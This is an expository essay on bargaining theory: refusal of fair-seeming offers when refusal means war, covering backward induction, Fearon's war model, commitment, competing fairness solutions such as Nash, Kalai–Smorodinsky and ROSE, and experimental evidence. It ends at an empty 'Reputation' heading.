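# Refusing Fair-Seeming Offers When Refusal Means War: Fairness Commitments in Bargaining Games

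## The ultimatum game when refusal means war

The ultimatum game models bargaining with a single offer. One side, the proposer, suggests how to divide something valuable, and the other side, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts, both sides receive what the proposer suggested; if it refuses, both get nothing. The economist Werner Güth began preparing the first experiment on the game at the University of Cologne in 1977, as Güth and Kocher recall in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (2013), and researchers have since published thousands more.

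Real negotiations often reduce to a similar game. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, imagines the only used car for sale in a town, worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer. Any price in between benefits both. But if the buyer clearly will not go above $5,300, the owner must choose between a tenth of the $3,000 gain and no sale.

When the two sides can fight over the prize, it remains available after a refusal, and each side has some chance of winning it but loses something by fighting. "War" here means any harmful outcome that follows refusal, so a strike or a lawsuit may count. The laboratory game is the special case in which war is worth zero to both sides. If both expect war to be worse than the deal on the table, it is hard to see why a responder would ever refuse, especially when the offer looks fair.

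### The standard solution

Game theorists solve the game by backward induction: they work out the last move first, then what the earlier mover will do given that move. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, goes through the steps for two people splitting a sum *c*. The proposer offers *x*, any amount from 0 to *c*. If the responder accepts, the proposer gets *c* − *x* and the responder gets *x*. If the responder refuses, both get 0. Each person cares only about how much money they receive.

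Take the responder's decision. Any offer above 0 beats the nothing that follows refusal, so the responder accepts it. An offer of exactly 0 leaves the responder indifferent. Such a responder therefore has only two sensible plans, to accept everything or to accept everything except 0. Now take the proposer. Against a responder who accepts everything, it does best to offer 0 and keep the whole sum. Against a responder who balks only at 0, it has no best offer, because whatever positive amount it has in mind, half that amount would also get through. A plan to balk only at 0 thus cannot form part of any solution, and one solution remains: the proposer offers nothing and the responder accepts. (The oddity about 0 comes from treating money as infinitely divisible. If the smallest unit is a cent, there are other solutions, but the responder never gets more than one cent in any of them.)

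This solution is called a subgame perfect equilibrium. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. Subgame perfection also requires the strategies to be best responses at every point the game could reach, including points that these strategies never lead to. Reinhard Selten introduced the idea in a 1965 paper and refined it in another in 1975. The University of Bonn's *Prof. em. Dr. Dr. h. c. mult. Reinhard Selten* attributes his Nobel prize in economics to these two papers, because they excluded equilibria that rest on threats nobody should believe.

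The ultimatum game has many Nash equilibria. Suppose the sum is 100 and the responder plans to accept 50 or more and refuse anything less. The proposer's best response is to offer 50, which the responder accepts. Neither can gain by changing its plan alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and the responder gets half instead of nothing. Its plan to refuse 49 doesn't reduce its payoff, because the proposer never offers 49. The same argument applies to other thresholds. In *Learning To Be Imperfect*, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) divide a pie into 40 units, let the proposer offer any whole number from 1 to 40, and describe the responder by the smallest offer it would take. This game has 40 such equilibria, one for each possible offer, and only the one in which the responder settles for a single unit is subgame perfect.

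The case against the other 39 is that they rely on threats that aren't credible. A threat is credible if the side making it would want to carry it out when the time came, but a responder who refuses an offer of 49 gives up 49. Lecture notes from UC San Diego call such a refusal "stupid" and conclude that the proposer should believe only a threat to refuse 0. On this view, a responder who says it will refuse anything less than half is bluffing, and the proposer should offer less anyway.

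Gale and colleagues argue, however, that players who learn by trial and error can easily settle on an equilibrium that fails Selten's test. In laboratory experiments, proposers usually offer 40 to 50 per cent, and responders often refuse low offers. The standard argument assumes that the responder cares only about its own payoff and, less obviously, that it makes up its mind afresh after seeing the offer. If either assumption is false, the responder may refuse, but the refusal has to be understood quite differently in each case.

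### War in place of nothing

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) represents war as a costly lottery. One side wins the whole prize with probability *p*, the other wins it with probability 1 − *p*, and each bears a cost whoever wins. A side's war payoff is its expected winnings minus its cost of fighting.

Consider a prize worth 100. The proposer would win a war over it with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 15.

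| | Proposer | Responder |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning the prize | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average winnings | 60 | 40 |
| Cost of fighting | 15 | 15 |
| War payoff | 45 | 25 |

The responder gains from any deal that gives it more than 25. The proposer gains from any deal that leaves it more than 45, and so gives the responder less than 55. Both sides therefore prefer any responder share between 25 and 55 to war, and these shares make up the bargaining range. The range is 30 wide, which is the sum of the two sides' costs of war. Its position depends on each side's chance of winning. If the proposer's chance rose to 0.8, the range would run from 5 to 35, which is just as wide but much worse for the responder.

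By the same backward induction as before, the responder accepts any offer that at least matches its war payoff of 25, so the proposer offers 25 and keeps 75. Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, give the general rule that the proposer demands its own chance of victory plus the responder's cost of war, which here is 60 plus 15. The threat of war raises the responder's payoff from zero, but only to what it would get by fighting. Avoiding war saves the two sides 30 in total, and the proposer gets all of it.

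The other kind of equilibrium also remains possible. If the responder would refuse every offer below 40, the proposer can offer 40 and keep 60, or offer less and fight for an expected 45, so it offers 40. The same reasoning holds for any threshold from 25 to 55. Above 55, the proposer would rather fight than offer that much, so a responder that insists on 60 gets a war and an expected payoff of 25.

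The single-offer game simplifies diplomacy crudely: refusal leads straight to war and an accepted deal is binding, whereas real governments can keep talking after a refusal or break an agreement. Fey and colleagues relaxed both rules in models where the proposer is unsure how much the responder would lose from war. Letting the proposer withdraw an accepted offer did not change the course of play. Letting it keep bargaining after a refusal could produce some delay, but behaviour returned to that of the single-offer game as the loss from waiting fell to zero. The simplification therefore appears not to be misleading on this point.

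### The inefficiency puzzle

If war wastes value, some deal must be better for both sides, so it is puzzling that they don't take it. In Fearon's example, two players divide $100, and either can force a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 leaves both better off. Baliga and Sjostrom quote an earlier version of this argument, in which Brito and Intriligator (1985) say that both parties would gain if the expected loser compensated the expected winner without a war. In the running example, the two sides could divide the prize 60 to 40, in line with their chances of victory, and each would get 15 more than it expects from fighting.

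Fearon mainly criticized a common explanation of war, that leaders fight when they expect the benefits to exceed the costs. In the running example, both sides expect a positive payoff from war, yet both would prefer any of a range of deals. An explanation of war therefore has to show what stops them from reaching one.

The result requires three assumptions, none of which Fearon considered very strong. First, there is some true probability that each side would win, even if the sides estimate it differently. Second, neither side likes gambling over the prize. If they dislike risk, the range grows, because a certain share is then worth more to them relative to a gamble. Third, the prize can be divided finely enough for some division to fall inside the range. A throne is hard to divide, but rivals could in principle pay each other off or take turns.

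Fearon found two convincing explanations for why rational states miss a deal. Each may hide or exaggerate its strength, or a state may be unable to promise that it will keep to the bargain later, for instance once it has grown stronger. Fearon calls the second a "commitment problem" because a side cannot bind itself to honour a deal, whereas the commitments discussed below bind a side to refuse one.

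Once both of Fearon's obstacles are removed, war never occurs in the single-offer model. The proposer knows the responder's war payoff and offers just enough to match it, and the responder accepts. Suppose instead that the proposer offers 30 and the responder refuses. The responder gives up 5 and the proposer gives up 25. If the refused offer is 40, the responder gives up 15. Hidden strength and fear of later betrayal cannot explain such a refusal, because the example contains neither.

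### Preference, threat and commitment

To an observer a refusal is one event: an offer, the word no, and then a war. Very different things can lie behind it.

Refusal may express a preference. The figures above count only shares of the prize and costs of fighting, and the responder may care about more than that. Suppose it resents a lopsided deal so much that accepting 30 feels like accepting 20. War is worth 25, so refusing is its best response, and there is no paradox. Including the resentment in the payoffs would narrow the bargaining range, and a proposer who knew about it would offer more.

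A threat is different because it is meant to influence the offer before it is made. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) distinguishes a threat that only reports the speaker's incentives from one that the speaker would not want to carry out. A responder that says "We will refuse anything under 25" is reporting what it would do anyway, which helps both sides avoid a mistake. A responder that says "We will refuse anything under 40" is using the prospect of mutual harm to get a better offer. If the proposer believes the threat, the responder gets 40 and never has to act on it. If the proposer does not believe it and offers 30, a responder that has done nothing except talk will accept.

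A commitment could make the larger threat believable. A commitment is anything that fixes in advance how a side will act, so that it cannot or will not reconsider when the time comes. In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, forfeiting $5,000 if he does. Buying at $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away, so he will walk away, and the seller can see that. The responder in the running example could do the same by signing a contract to pay an outsider 20 if it accepts less than 40. Accepting 30 would then leave it with 10, against 25 from war, so a proposer who knows about the contract offers 40.

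Schelling's general principle, in a phrase borrowed from accident law, is that the committed side leaves the other with the "last clear chance" to avoid the collision. Giving up freedom of choice can therefore strengthen a bargainer's position, but the other side has to know about the commitment. If the proposer never hears of the responder's contract, the contract won't improve the offer and may lead to war. A contract is also less binding than it looks, since the proposer might pay the outsider to tear it up.

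A commitment need not be a contract. Schelling observed that negotiators find it much easier to stand firm on a principle, such as profit sharing, than on an arbitrary figure, such as $2.07½, even when the principle yields that figure. A standard of fairness seems to be such a principle. But commitment can also support unfair demands. With a somewhat larger penalty in its contract, the responder could hold out for 54 as easily as for 40, and the proposer would still offer it because the remaining 46 exceeds its war payoff of 45.

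Why would a responder refuse an offer that both sides know is better than war, even one that looks fair? Part of the difficulty is that the offer may look fair to only one side. A proposer can defend offering 40 because each side then gains 15 over war, while the responder thinks it is owed an even split of 50. Another question is whether refusing is rational. Yudkowsky notes that under the standard academic theory of decision, which evaluates an act by what it causes, a responder offered $1 out of $10 should take it and people who refuse are making a mistake, but he disputes that conclusion.

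The second question has two parts, because one can judge the refusal *ex ante*, before the responder knows what the proposer will do, or *ex post*, once the offer is on the table. *Ex ante*, a commitment to refuse anything below 40 looks excellent, because the responder can expect 40 instead of the 25 it would otherwise get. *Ex post*, if the proposer has offered 30 anyway, the responder can keep its commitment only by fighting a war from which it expects to get 25.

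## What makes an offer fair, and why honest parties disagree

In the running example, an offer of 40 gives the two sides equal gains over war but leaves the responder 10 short of an equal share. Each side can appeal to equality, but no offer provides both equal gains and equal shares, because a 50–50 split would give the responder a gain of 25 and the proposer only 5.

Neither rule is obviously right. Equal shares does not depend on what the sides could get without a deal, so it sometimes rules a deal out. If the proposer's chance of victory rose from 0.6 to 0.8, its war payoff would rise to 65, and it would fight rather than settle for 50. Equal gains always lies inside the bargaining range, but it gives a stronger side a larger share. The same rise in the proposer's chance of victory would cut the "fair" offer from 40 to 20, and a responder can reasonably deny that a better army gives anyone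 a right to more.

Each side also tends to pick the view of fairness that favours it, as Nalebuff (2019) observes. He describes negotiating with a company that was 2,000 times the size of his and could buy ingredients so much more cheaply that a deal would save $5 million. An equal split would have given each company $2.5 million, while a split in proportion to size would have given his about $2,500. But self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because two people with nothing at stake could disagree about the offer of 40 for the reasons just given.

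### Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and Shapley

Game theorists have tried to settle what is fair with formulas. The lecture notes *Barganing solutions* (2026) describe a bargaining problem by the set of payoff pairs that the sides can reach by agreement and the pair they get without one. A bargaining solution is a function that picks one reachable pair for every such problem. When refusal means war, the pair without agreement is the war payoffs, *d*P for the proposer and *d*R for the responder. The payoffs from an agreement, *u*P and *u*R, measure how much each side values it, so they need not add up to a fixed total.

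John Nash's solution, from 1950, is the agreement that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible:

(*u*P − *d*P) × (*u*R − *d*R)

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rival in 1975. Let *m*P be the most the proposer could get without leaving the responder worse off than in war, and let *m*R be the most the responder could get on the same condition. Their solution is the best agreement for which

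(*u*P − *d*P) / (*m*P − *d*P) = (*u*R − *d*R) / (*m*R − *d*R)

Each side therefore gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for.

Lloyd Shapley's value applies to any number of players who produce something together. Let *v*(*S*) be what a group *S* can secure by itself. Player *i* receives

Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *n* is the number of players and the sum runs over all groups *S* that leave *i* out. In words, the players join one at a time, each takes whatever its arrival adds, and the formula averages over every possible order of arrival. With two sides, the responder gets half of what it can secure alone plus half of what it adds to the proposer.

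All three solutions give an offer of 40 in the running example. Nash's product, (55 − *x*)(*x* − 25) for an offer of *x*, is largest at 40. At that offer each side gets half of its largest possible gain of 30, which meets Kalai and Smorodinsky's requirement that the two fractions be equal. The responder's Shapley value is ½ × 25 + ½ × (100 − 45), which is also 40. The three agree because, as Kalai and Kalai (2011) point out in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, all the major solutions reduce to splitting the gain over the fallback equally when two sides can pay each other in money and value money at a constant rate.

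### Where the formulas part

The solutions can differ when one side's loss does not equal the other's gain. Suppose war is worth zero to both sides, and three agreements are available, with payoffs of (0, 100), (60, 80) and (100, 0), where the proposer's payoff comes first. The sides can also choose between agreements by lottery, so their best possible expected payoffs lie on the two line segments that join these points in order.

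Nash's solution is (60, 80), where the product of the gains is 4,800. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives both sides the same amount, because each could get at most 100. The best such point is about (66.7, 66.7), which the sides can reach with a lottery that gives a five-sixths chance of (60, 80) and a one-sixth chance of (100, 0). The product there is about 4,444.

A proposer who sincerely believes in the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and offers that lottery is, by its own standard, offering complete equality. A responder who holds Nash's standard thinks the proposer is taking 6.7 more than its due and leaving the responder 13.3 short. If the responder refuses, both get nothing.

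It is hard to say which of them is mistaken, because both solutions meet the most widely accepted conditions. Each gives an agreement that can't be made better for both sides, and the result doesn't change if the sides swap names or if a side's satisfaction is measured in different units. The solutions differ on what should happen when the set of possible agreements changes.

| Possible agreements | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
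|---|---|---|
| The original set | (60, 80) | (66.7, 66.7) |
| Remove everything worth more than 60 to the proposer | (60, 80) | (50, 83.3) |
| Add agreements up to a line from (0, 100) to (100, 70) | (100, 70) | (76.9, 76.9) |

Removing the proposer's favourite agreements does not change Nash's solution, because nobody was going to choose them. A defender of that solution will say that options nobody takes should be irrelevant. But a proposer that could have held out for 100 seems to have conceded something by settling for 60, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it 16.7 less when that option is removed.

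In the last row, the additions raise the most the responder can get at every proposer payoff above zero, yet the responder's share under Nash's solution falls from 80 to 70. Kalai and Smorodinsky criticized Nash's solution for this, and under theirs both sides gain from the change. Each solution thus has a property that seems sensible until one sees its consequences, and people can prefer either without being confused or greedy.

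### When a threat sets the baseline

A deeper difficulty is that all these solutions measure gains from what happens without agreement, which one party can make worse for the other. Suppose the proposer in the running example builds a weapon that would add 20 to the responder's cost of war without changing the proposer's own costs or chance of winning. The responder's war payoff falls from 25 to 5. Equal gains now gives the responder 30 and the proposer 70, since each is then 25 better off than in war. The proposer can defend an offer of 30 with the same argument it used for 40, without ever using the weapon.

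For a prize of 100, the responder's fair share under equal gains is

½ × (100 + *d*R − *d*P)

Each unit by which the proposer makes war worse for the responder therefore shifts half a unit of the prize to the proposer. If the weapon had also made war 20 units worse for the proposer, the fair offer would have stayed at 40. A side gains an advantage when it can make war worse for the other while harming itself less, so an offer may look fair only because a threat set the baseline.

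In the weapon example, someone means to fight, but Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, give a case in which nobody would want to carry out the threat. Player 1 chooses up or down while player 2 chooses left or right. Up and left yields 1 to player 1 and 5 to player 2, up and right yields 2 and 4, and down yields nothing for either. Player 1 always does better with up, so without a bargain they end at 1 and 5. But Nash proposed in 1953 that each side first declare what it will do if talks fail, and that they then split the gain over that outcome equally. Player 1 declares down, so the division becomes 3 and 3, and player 2 gives up 2 to prevent something that would have hurt them both. If playing down against left lowered player 1's payoff by 1, the division would be 2.5 and 3.5, because a threat is worth less when carrying it out would hurt the player making it more.

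Kohlberg and Neyman regard this sensitivity to threats as an advantage, because they want to know what a player's position is worth, and the power to threaten is part of that position. They may well be right for that purpose, but it doesn't follow that player 2 would be treating player 1 unfairly by refusing to pay.

### CoCo and ROSE

Kalai and Kalai reached the same solution for two-player games by a different method. They split any game into a cooperative part, in which both players receive the average of their two payoffs, and a competitive part, in which one player gains what the other loses. The cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value adds the best result of the cooperative part to the result of good play in the competitive part. If *M* is the largest total the players can reach, and *L* is twice what player 1 wins in the competitive part, then player 1 gets ½*M* + ½*L* and player 2 gets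 ½*M* − ½*L*.

Their example has two hot-dog vendors choosing between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer, vendor 2 makes $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. The best total is $680, with vendor 1 at the beach and vendor 2 at the airport, and half of that is $340. In the competitive part, both go to the beach, where vendor 1 wins $100. The CoCo value is therefore $440 for vendor 1 and $240 for vendor 2, and vendor 1 pays vendor 2 $160 to stay at the airport. Few people would object, since both vendors would have gone to the beach without a deal.

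In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor objects that, in richer settings, the CoCo value gives everyone a reason to invent nastier ways of hurting others, to get better terms for themselves rather than to use them. If you acquire an option that you don't care about but the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid, the CoCo value can entitle you to $500 for not using it.

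Diffractor traces the problem to one of the value's axioms, that a player should never lose by having more options. Kalai and Kalai defend the axiom by arguing that an arbiter should not punish players for revealing what they can do, since more options can raise the total. The game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses face, is a counterexample. A driver whose car came without a steering wheel cannot swerve, so any sensible opponent gives way. Once the car has a wheel, the opponent can start insisting that the driver take a turn at swerving. Similarly, you might pay someone who was bound by accident to harm you, but that is no reason to pay someone who could choose not to.

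One repair is to use as the baseline what each side would actually do if talks failed, with neither choosing its fallback to frighten the other. In Kohlberg and Neyman's game, player 1 would then play up, and the fair division would return to 1 and 5. But many games have several such fallbacks, and Diffractor had no principled way to choose between them. A commenter made the more basic objection that the repair assumes the sides reconsider once talks have failed. An updateless agent, which acts on the policy it would have chosen beforehand, might carry out a threat that hurts it if having that policy benefits it overall.

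Diffractor's later proposal is the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". It starts from half of the best total, as the CoCo value does, but replaces the contest that decides who gets more than half. Imagine that side 1 moves first. It fixes a move, works out the most that side 2 could then get by suiting itself, and pays side 2 just enough to choose the response with the highest total instead. Side 1 keeps the rest. Let *E*1 be the most it can keep in this way, and *E*2 the most that side 2 could keep if it moved first. Then side 1 gets

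½*M* + ½(*E*1 − *E*2)

and side 2 gets the remainder of *M*.

In Kohlberg and Neyman's game, player 1 can move first and play up. The total is then 6, and player 2 could get 5 unaided, so player 1 can keep 1. By the same reasoning, player 2 can move first, play left and keep 5. The ROSE value is therefore 1 for player 1 and 5 for player 2. Player 1 gains nothing by threatening to play down, because down leaves nothing to extract.

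Diffractor proved a general version of this result. The ROSE values don't change when every player gets buttons that destroy other players' payoffs without reducing their own. To see why, suppose that after your move the best total is 100 and your rival could get 40 by maximizing its own payoff, so you can keep 60. A button that destroys 30 of your rival's payoff whatever it does would reduce the best total to 70 and the amount your rival could get to 10. Both fall by 30, so you can still keep only 60.

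The proof depends on the words "whatever it does". If you harm your rival only when it responds in ways you dislike, its best alternative gets worse while the total you are aiming for stays intact, so you can extract more. Diffractor concedes that such conditional threats still work. That is a large concession for this subject, because war is a conditional threat that harms the responder only if the responder refuses.

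If the running example is treated as a game in which the sides fight unless they name the same division, the proposer could extract 75 by moving first, and the responder could extract 55 by doing the same. The ROSE value is therefore 60 for the proposer and 40 for the responder. Once the proposer has its weapon, it can extract 95, and the responder's share drops to 30, as it did under equal gains.

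ROSE and equal gains give different results when the weapon is more destructive. Under ROSE, even a weapon that made war worth −1,000 to the responder could not push the responder's share below 27.5, because the proposer can never extract more than the whole prize of 100. Under equal gains, the same weapon would entitle the proposer to the entire prize and a further payment of 472.5. Diffractor's point is that threats still work under ROSE, but their effect is proportional to what the threatener gets out of them rather than to how much they would hurt.

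Some bargaining problems also have several ROSE solutions, so two sides who both accept ROSE could still disagree about the division. Diffractor has since found a candidate that provably avoids the conditional-threat problem, but says much of the work on it remains to be done.

### Is any standard privileged?

The economist John Harsanyi thought that rationality favours symmetric treatment, because a rational bargainer will not expect an equally rational opponent to concede more than he himself would in the same position. On this view, two sides in identical positions should split the gain equally, and a general standard should extend this symmetric treatment to cases where their positions differ.

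In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call a standard impartial if swapping the players doesn't change it. In a symmetric game where the players can toss a coin together, all impartial standards select the same outcome. Impartiality also excludes some bad outcomes in asymmetric games. If one agreement is worth 15 and 10 to the two players and another is worth 1 and 11, no impartial standard ranks the second higher.

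Two people want to go to the same concert. Bach is worth 4 to one and 1 to the other, Stravinsky is worth 2 to each, and going separately is worth nothing. Bach gives the highest total, while Stravinsky is best for whoever does worse. Tossing a coin between them gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximizes Nash's product of the two payoffs. Stastny and colleagues conclude that impartiality can rule out unreasonable demands in a lopsided game and still leave room for reasonable people to disagree. In their simulations, learning agents trained on different standards often failed to cooperate. The running example is also lopsided, since the sides have different war payoffs.

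Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, rejected even Harsanyi's starting assumption of symmetry. He argued that rational players may well settle on a symmetric division, but nobody has shown that settling on an asymmetric one would be irrational, so building symmetry into the definition of rationality begs the question. The assumption also hides much of what bargainers do. In one of his examples, the negotiating room has a turnstile that lets a player leave but not return, and his last offer stands after he leaves. Whoever gets out first wins, because the other can only accept the offer or lose everything. Assuming that the players are alike in every respect, including their distance from the turnstile, removes what makes the game interesting.

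Schelling replaced Harsanyi's argument for symmetry with a more modest one. Bargainers need to converge on the same expectation, and they can converge on any division that stands out to both of them, which game theorists call a focal point. An equal split often stands out, and Nash's solution may stand out to two people who have only a diagram of payoffs to go on. But a river can stand out just as clearly to two armies looking for a place to stop, even if it leaves one of them with the better land. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite had derived a solution that conflicts with Nash's, and Schelling inferred that even mathematicians may not share enough of an aesthetic to coordinate on one answer. We can therefore only find out whether bargainers will settle on a symmetric division in a particular case by observing them.

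*Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reviews experiments in which the equal split is often the most common agreement, though some players may like equality whether or not it helps them coordinate. Players do not always equalize the same thing. In one series of experiments, Alvin Roth and his colleagues had pairs bargain over 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a one per cent chance of winning a prize, and the two players' prizes could differ in value. Nash's solution is 50 tickets each, whatever the prizes. Players who knew only their own prize often agreed on that. When both knew both prizes, they often equalized expected winnings instead, which for prizes of $20 and $5 would mean 20 tickets for the player with the $20 prize and 80 for the other. A later experiment showed that the decisive factor was whether the player with the smaller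 prize knew both prizes. If that player did not, agreements tended towards 50–50.

In another experiment, pairs of players could earn £10 by pooling four aces, which the experimenters had dealt at random. When each player held two aces, 95 per cent demanded £5. When one held a single ace and the other held three, only about half did. A third of those with one ace asked for £2.50, as if each ace had earned its holder a quarter of the money. Of those with three, 12 per cent demanded the matching £7.50, and 24 per cent demanded £6, which is between an equal split and a proportional one. A random deal was enough to give players a second idea of what was fair, and many were willing to compromise between the two.

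Focal points that have nothing to do with payoffs are more fragile. Vincent Crawford and his colleagues asked people to match a partner's choice between two options, only one of which had an eye-catching label. When both options paid everyone $5, two players picked at random would have matched 64 per cent of the time. When each option instead favoured a different player, paying that player $5.10 and the other $5, the rate fell to 38 per cent. This is a reason to doubt that sides with a whole prize at stake will converge on a standard merely because it is prominent.

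Societies may still settle on standards of fairness, but those standards may differ. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, models people who can impose outcomes that break a social norm, at a cost to themselves, and works out which norm is easiest to sustain. Depending on the assumptions about technology, it may be Nash's solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution or an equal split of the money. A proposer and a responder from societies with different norms could each honestly believe the other was demanding too much.

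## Reasons to refuse that do not depend on fairness

A responder may refuse a fair-looking offer even if it doesn't care about fairness. It may have concluded that refusing will leave it better off, for reasons the proposer cannot see or change.

### Hidden strength

Suppose the responder in the running example has secretly improved its army and would win a war with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4. Its war payoff is now 60 − 15, or 45. The proposer still thinks that payoff is 25 and offers 40, believing that this splits the gains equally. The responder refuses because 40 is less than 45. At the true odds, the proposer's war payoff is only 25, so both sides would still prefer war to be avoided by any deal that gives the responder between 45 and 75, but the proposer doesn't know the true odds.

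Fearon argues that a responder can't get a better offer just by saying it is strong. If the proposer made a better offer to any responder that claimed to be strong, weak responders would make the same claim. A sensible proposer therefore offers what it would have offered anyway. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders expected Russia to talk that way whether or not it meant to fight. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg.

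Evidence would be more convincing than talk, but revealing it can weaken a side's position. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Almost all historians who have studied the case closely think its government would have compromised, according to Fearon, but it could not show Russia how it planned to win without making victory less likely. A strong side can also do something a weaker one would not dare to, such as mobilizing its troops. Such signals are believable because they risk starting the war they are meant to prevent.

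Ignorance alone does not force the proposer into war, because it could always offer enough to satisfy a strong responder. Suppose it thinks there is a probability *s* that the responder is strong. If it offers 45, either kind of responder accepts and the proposer keeps 55. If it offers 25, a weak responder accepts, leaving the proposer 75, but a strong one fights, leaving it an expected 25. The low offer is therefore worth

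75 − 50*s*

on average, which is more than 55 whenever *s* is below 0.4. A proposer that puts the probability at 0.2 expects 65 from the low offer, so it knowingly accepts a one-in-five chance of war. It would never offer 40, because a weak responder would have settled for 25 and a strong one will refuse 40 anyway. An offer of 40 comes from a proposer that is either sure it knows the responder's strength or trying to be fair.

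What the responder is hiding also matters. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, consider a case in which both sides know the odds of victory but not each other's costs of fighting. Whatever those costs are, both sides do better by dividing the prize in proportion to the odds, 60 to 40 in the original example, than by going to war, so both would accept that division if a mediator proposed it.

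When the odds themselves are secret, there may be no such remedy. Suppose war costs each side only 5, and the responder has a 0.2 probability of being strong. A strong responder won't accept less than 55. Any procedure that always avoids war must then give a weak responder 55 too, because it could pretend to be strong. That leaves the proposer with 45, less than the 51 it could expect from attacking without talks. No bargaining procedure can therefore guarantee peace here, and by Baliga and Sjöström's formula the chance of war is at least 8.6 per cent. With the original costs of 15, the proposer does better with the safe offer than by attacking, and war comes from its decision to gamble on a lower offer.

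### Growing weaker

A responder can also have reason to refuse when neither side has private information. Suppose the two sides must divide a prize of 100 in each of four years, and the winner of a war gets the whole prize for all remaining years. A war still reduces each side's total payoff by 15. Both sides know that the proposer's chance of winning is 0.6 this year and will be 0.9 from next year on.

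If the responder fights now, it has a 0.4 chance of winning 400, so war is worth 160 − 15, or 145. If it waits until next year, war will be worth only 0.1 × 300 − 15, or 15. The proposer makes every offer, as in Fearon's model, and from next year it only has to match what the responder could get by fighting. It would offer 10 in the second year, 5 in the third and nothing in the fourth. Even if the proposer handed over the entire prize this year, peace would bring the responder 115 in total, which is less than the 145 it can expect from fighting now.

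Both sides would prefer a steady division to war. At 40 a year, the responder would receive 160 and the proposer 240, compared with 145 and 225 from war. But the responder refuses 40 today because it cannot count on 40 tomorrow. Once the proposer is stronger, it will have no reason to keep offering 40, and nobody can force it to. In Fearon's account, a declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. A responder can have this fear without suspecting the proposer of malice or expecting an attack.

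*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) generalizes this point. A rising side cannot credibly promise to accept less than it could get by fighting. Next year the proposer could expect 0.9 × 300 − 15, or 255, from war, so it can credibly promise the responder at most 45 of the remaining 300, whoever makes the offers. Giving the responder all of this year's prize as well brings its total to 145, exactly what war is worth to it today. If the proposer's later chance of winning were above 0.9, no bargaining procedure could prevent war. In Powell's terms, war becomes unavoidable when power shifts by more than the sides save by not fighting.

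A commitment to refuse could prevent some of these wars. Fearon notes that a declining state would keep its bargaining power if it could bind itself to fight later rather than give in to bigger demands. Suppose the proposer's chance of winning a later war is 0.85. Without a commitment, the responder can expect only 30 from the later years, but it needs 45 on top of this year's 100. If it could bind itself to refuse anything below 50 in total for those years, the proposer would offer 50, because war would leave the proposer with 240 rather than 250. The responder could then accept a generous offer today.

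A concession can itself shift the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because the Finns did not trust Stalin to stop there, and the Winter War followed. Baliga and Sjöström call this "Ethelred's trap", after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders. War can be avoided if strength changes gradually with territory, because one side can then concede a little at a time, and at each step both sides prefer the next small deal to fighting. Powell explains that the danger comes from sudden shifts in strength, as when a single concession includes a mountain pass whose loss makes the rest of the country hard to defend.

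### Tingley's experiment

Historians cannot easily measure how much weight leaders gave to the future. Tingley therefore tested the argument in a laboratory in *The Dark Side of the Future*, with students playing for money. Player A offered player B a share of a dollar. If B accepted, they divided the dollar and might play another round. If B refused, each paid 20 cents, and a lottery gave one of them the whole dollar in that round and every later one. A's chance of winning the lottery was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 afterwards. The two treatments differed only in the probability of another round, which was 0.3 in one and 0.7 in the other.

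When another round is likely, refusing at the start is worth about $2.13 to B on average. Accepting even the full dollar is worth about $1.56, because B's position is so poor from then on, so in theory B should refuse every offer. When another round is unlikely, B should accept any offer of at least 73 cents.

Each treatment had 36 participants, in sessions of 12. Everyone played anonymously against each of the other 11 in the session, then played all 11 again. In this second series, players refused first-round offers at the following rates.

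| First-round offer | Another round unlikely | Another round likely |
|---|---|---|
| Any amount | 51% | 63% |
| At least 50 cents | 45% | 61% |
| At least 70 cents | 35% | 61% |

The difference across all offers could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08 on a one-sided test), but the difference for generous offers is much clearer (*p* < 0.01). Players seem to have needed practice, since the overall refusal rates in the first series were almost the same, at 55 and 54 per cent.

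The results support the direction of the theory better than its exact predictions. When another round was likely, players in B's position still accepted about four offers in ten, although the theory predicted they would accept none. When another round was unlikely, the average offer in the second series was 63 cents, which means many of the refusals in that series also made sense.

Tingley says the logic of the model has nothing to do with fairness, spite or reputation. The comparison between treatments fits that claim, since a simple dislike of small shares would have affected both. But fairness may still have played a part in the refusals common to the two treatments. Offers below half were rare, and players almost always refused them, which is consistent with both self-interest and a sense of fairness.

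### Reputation

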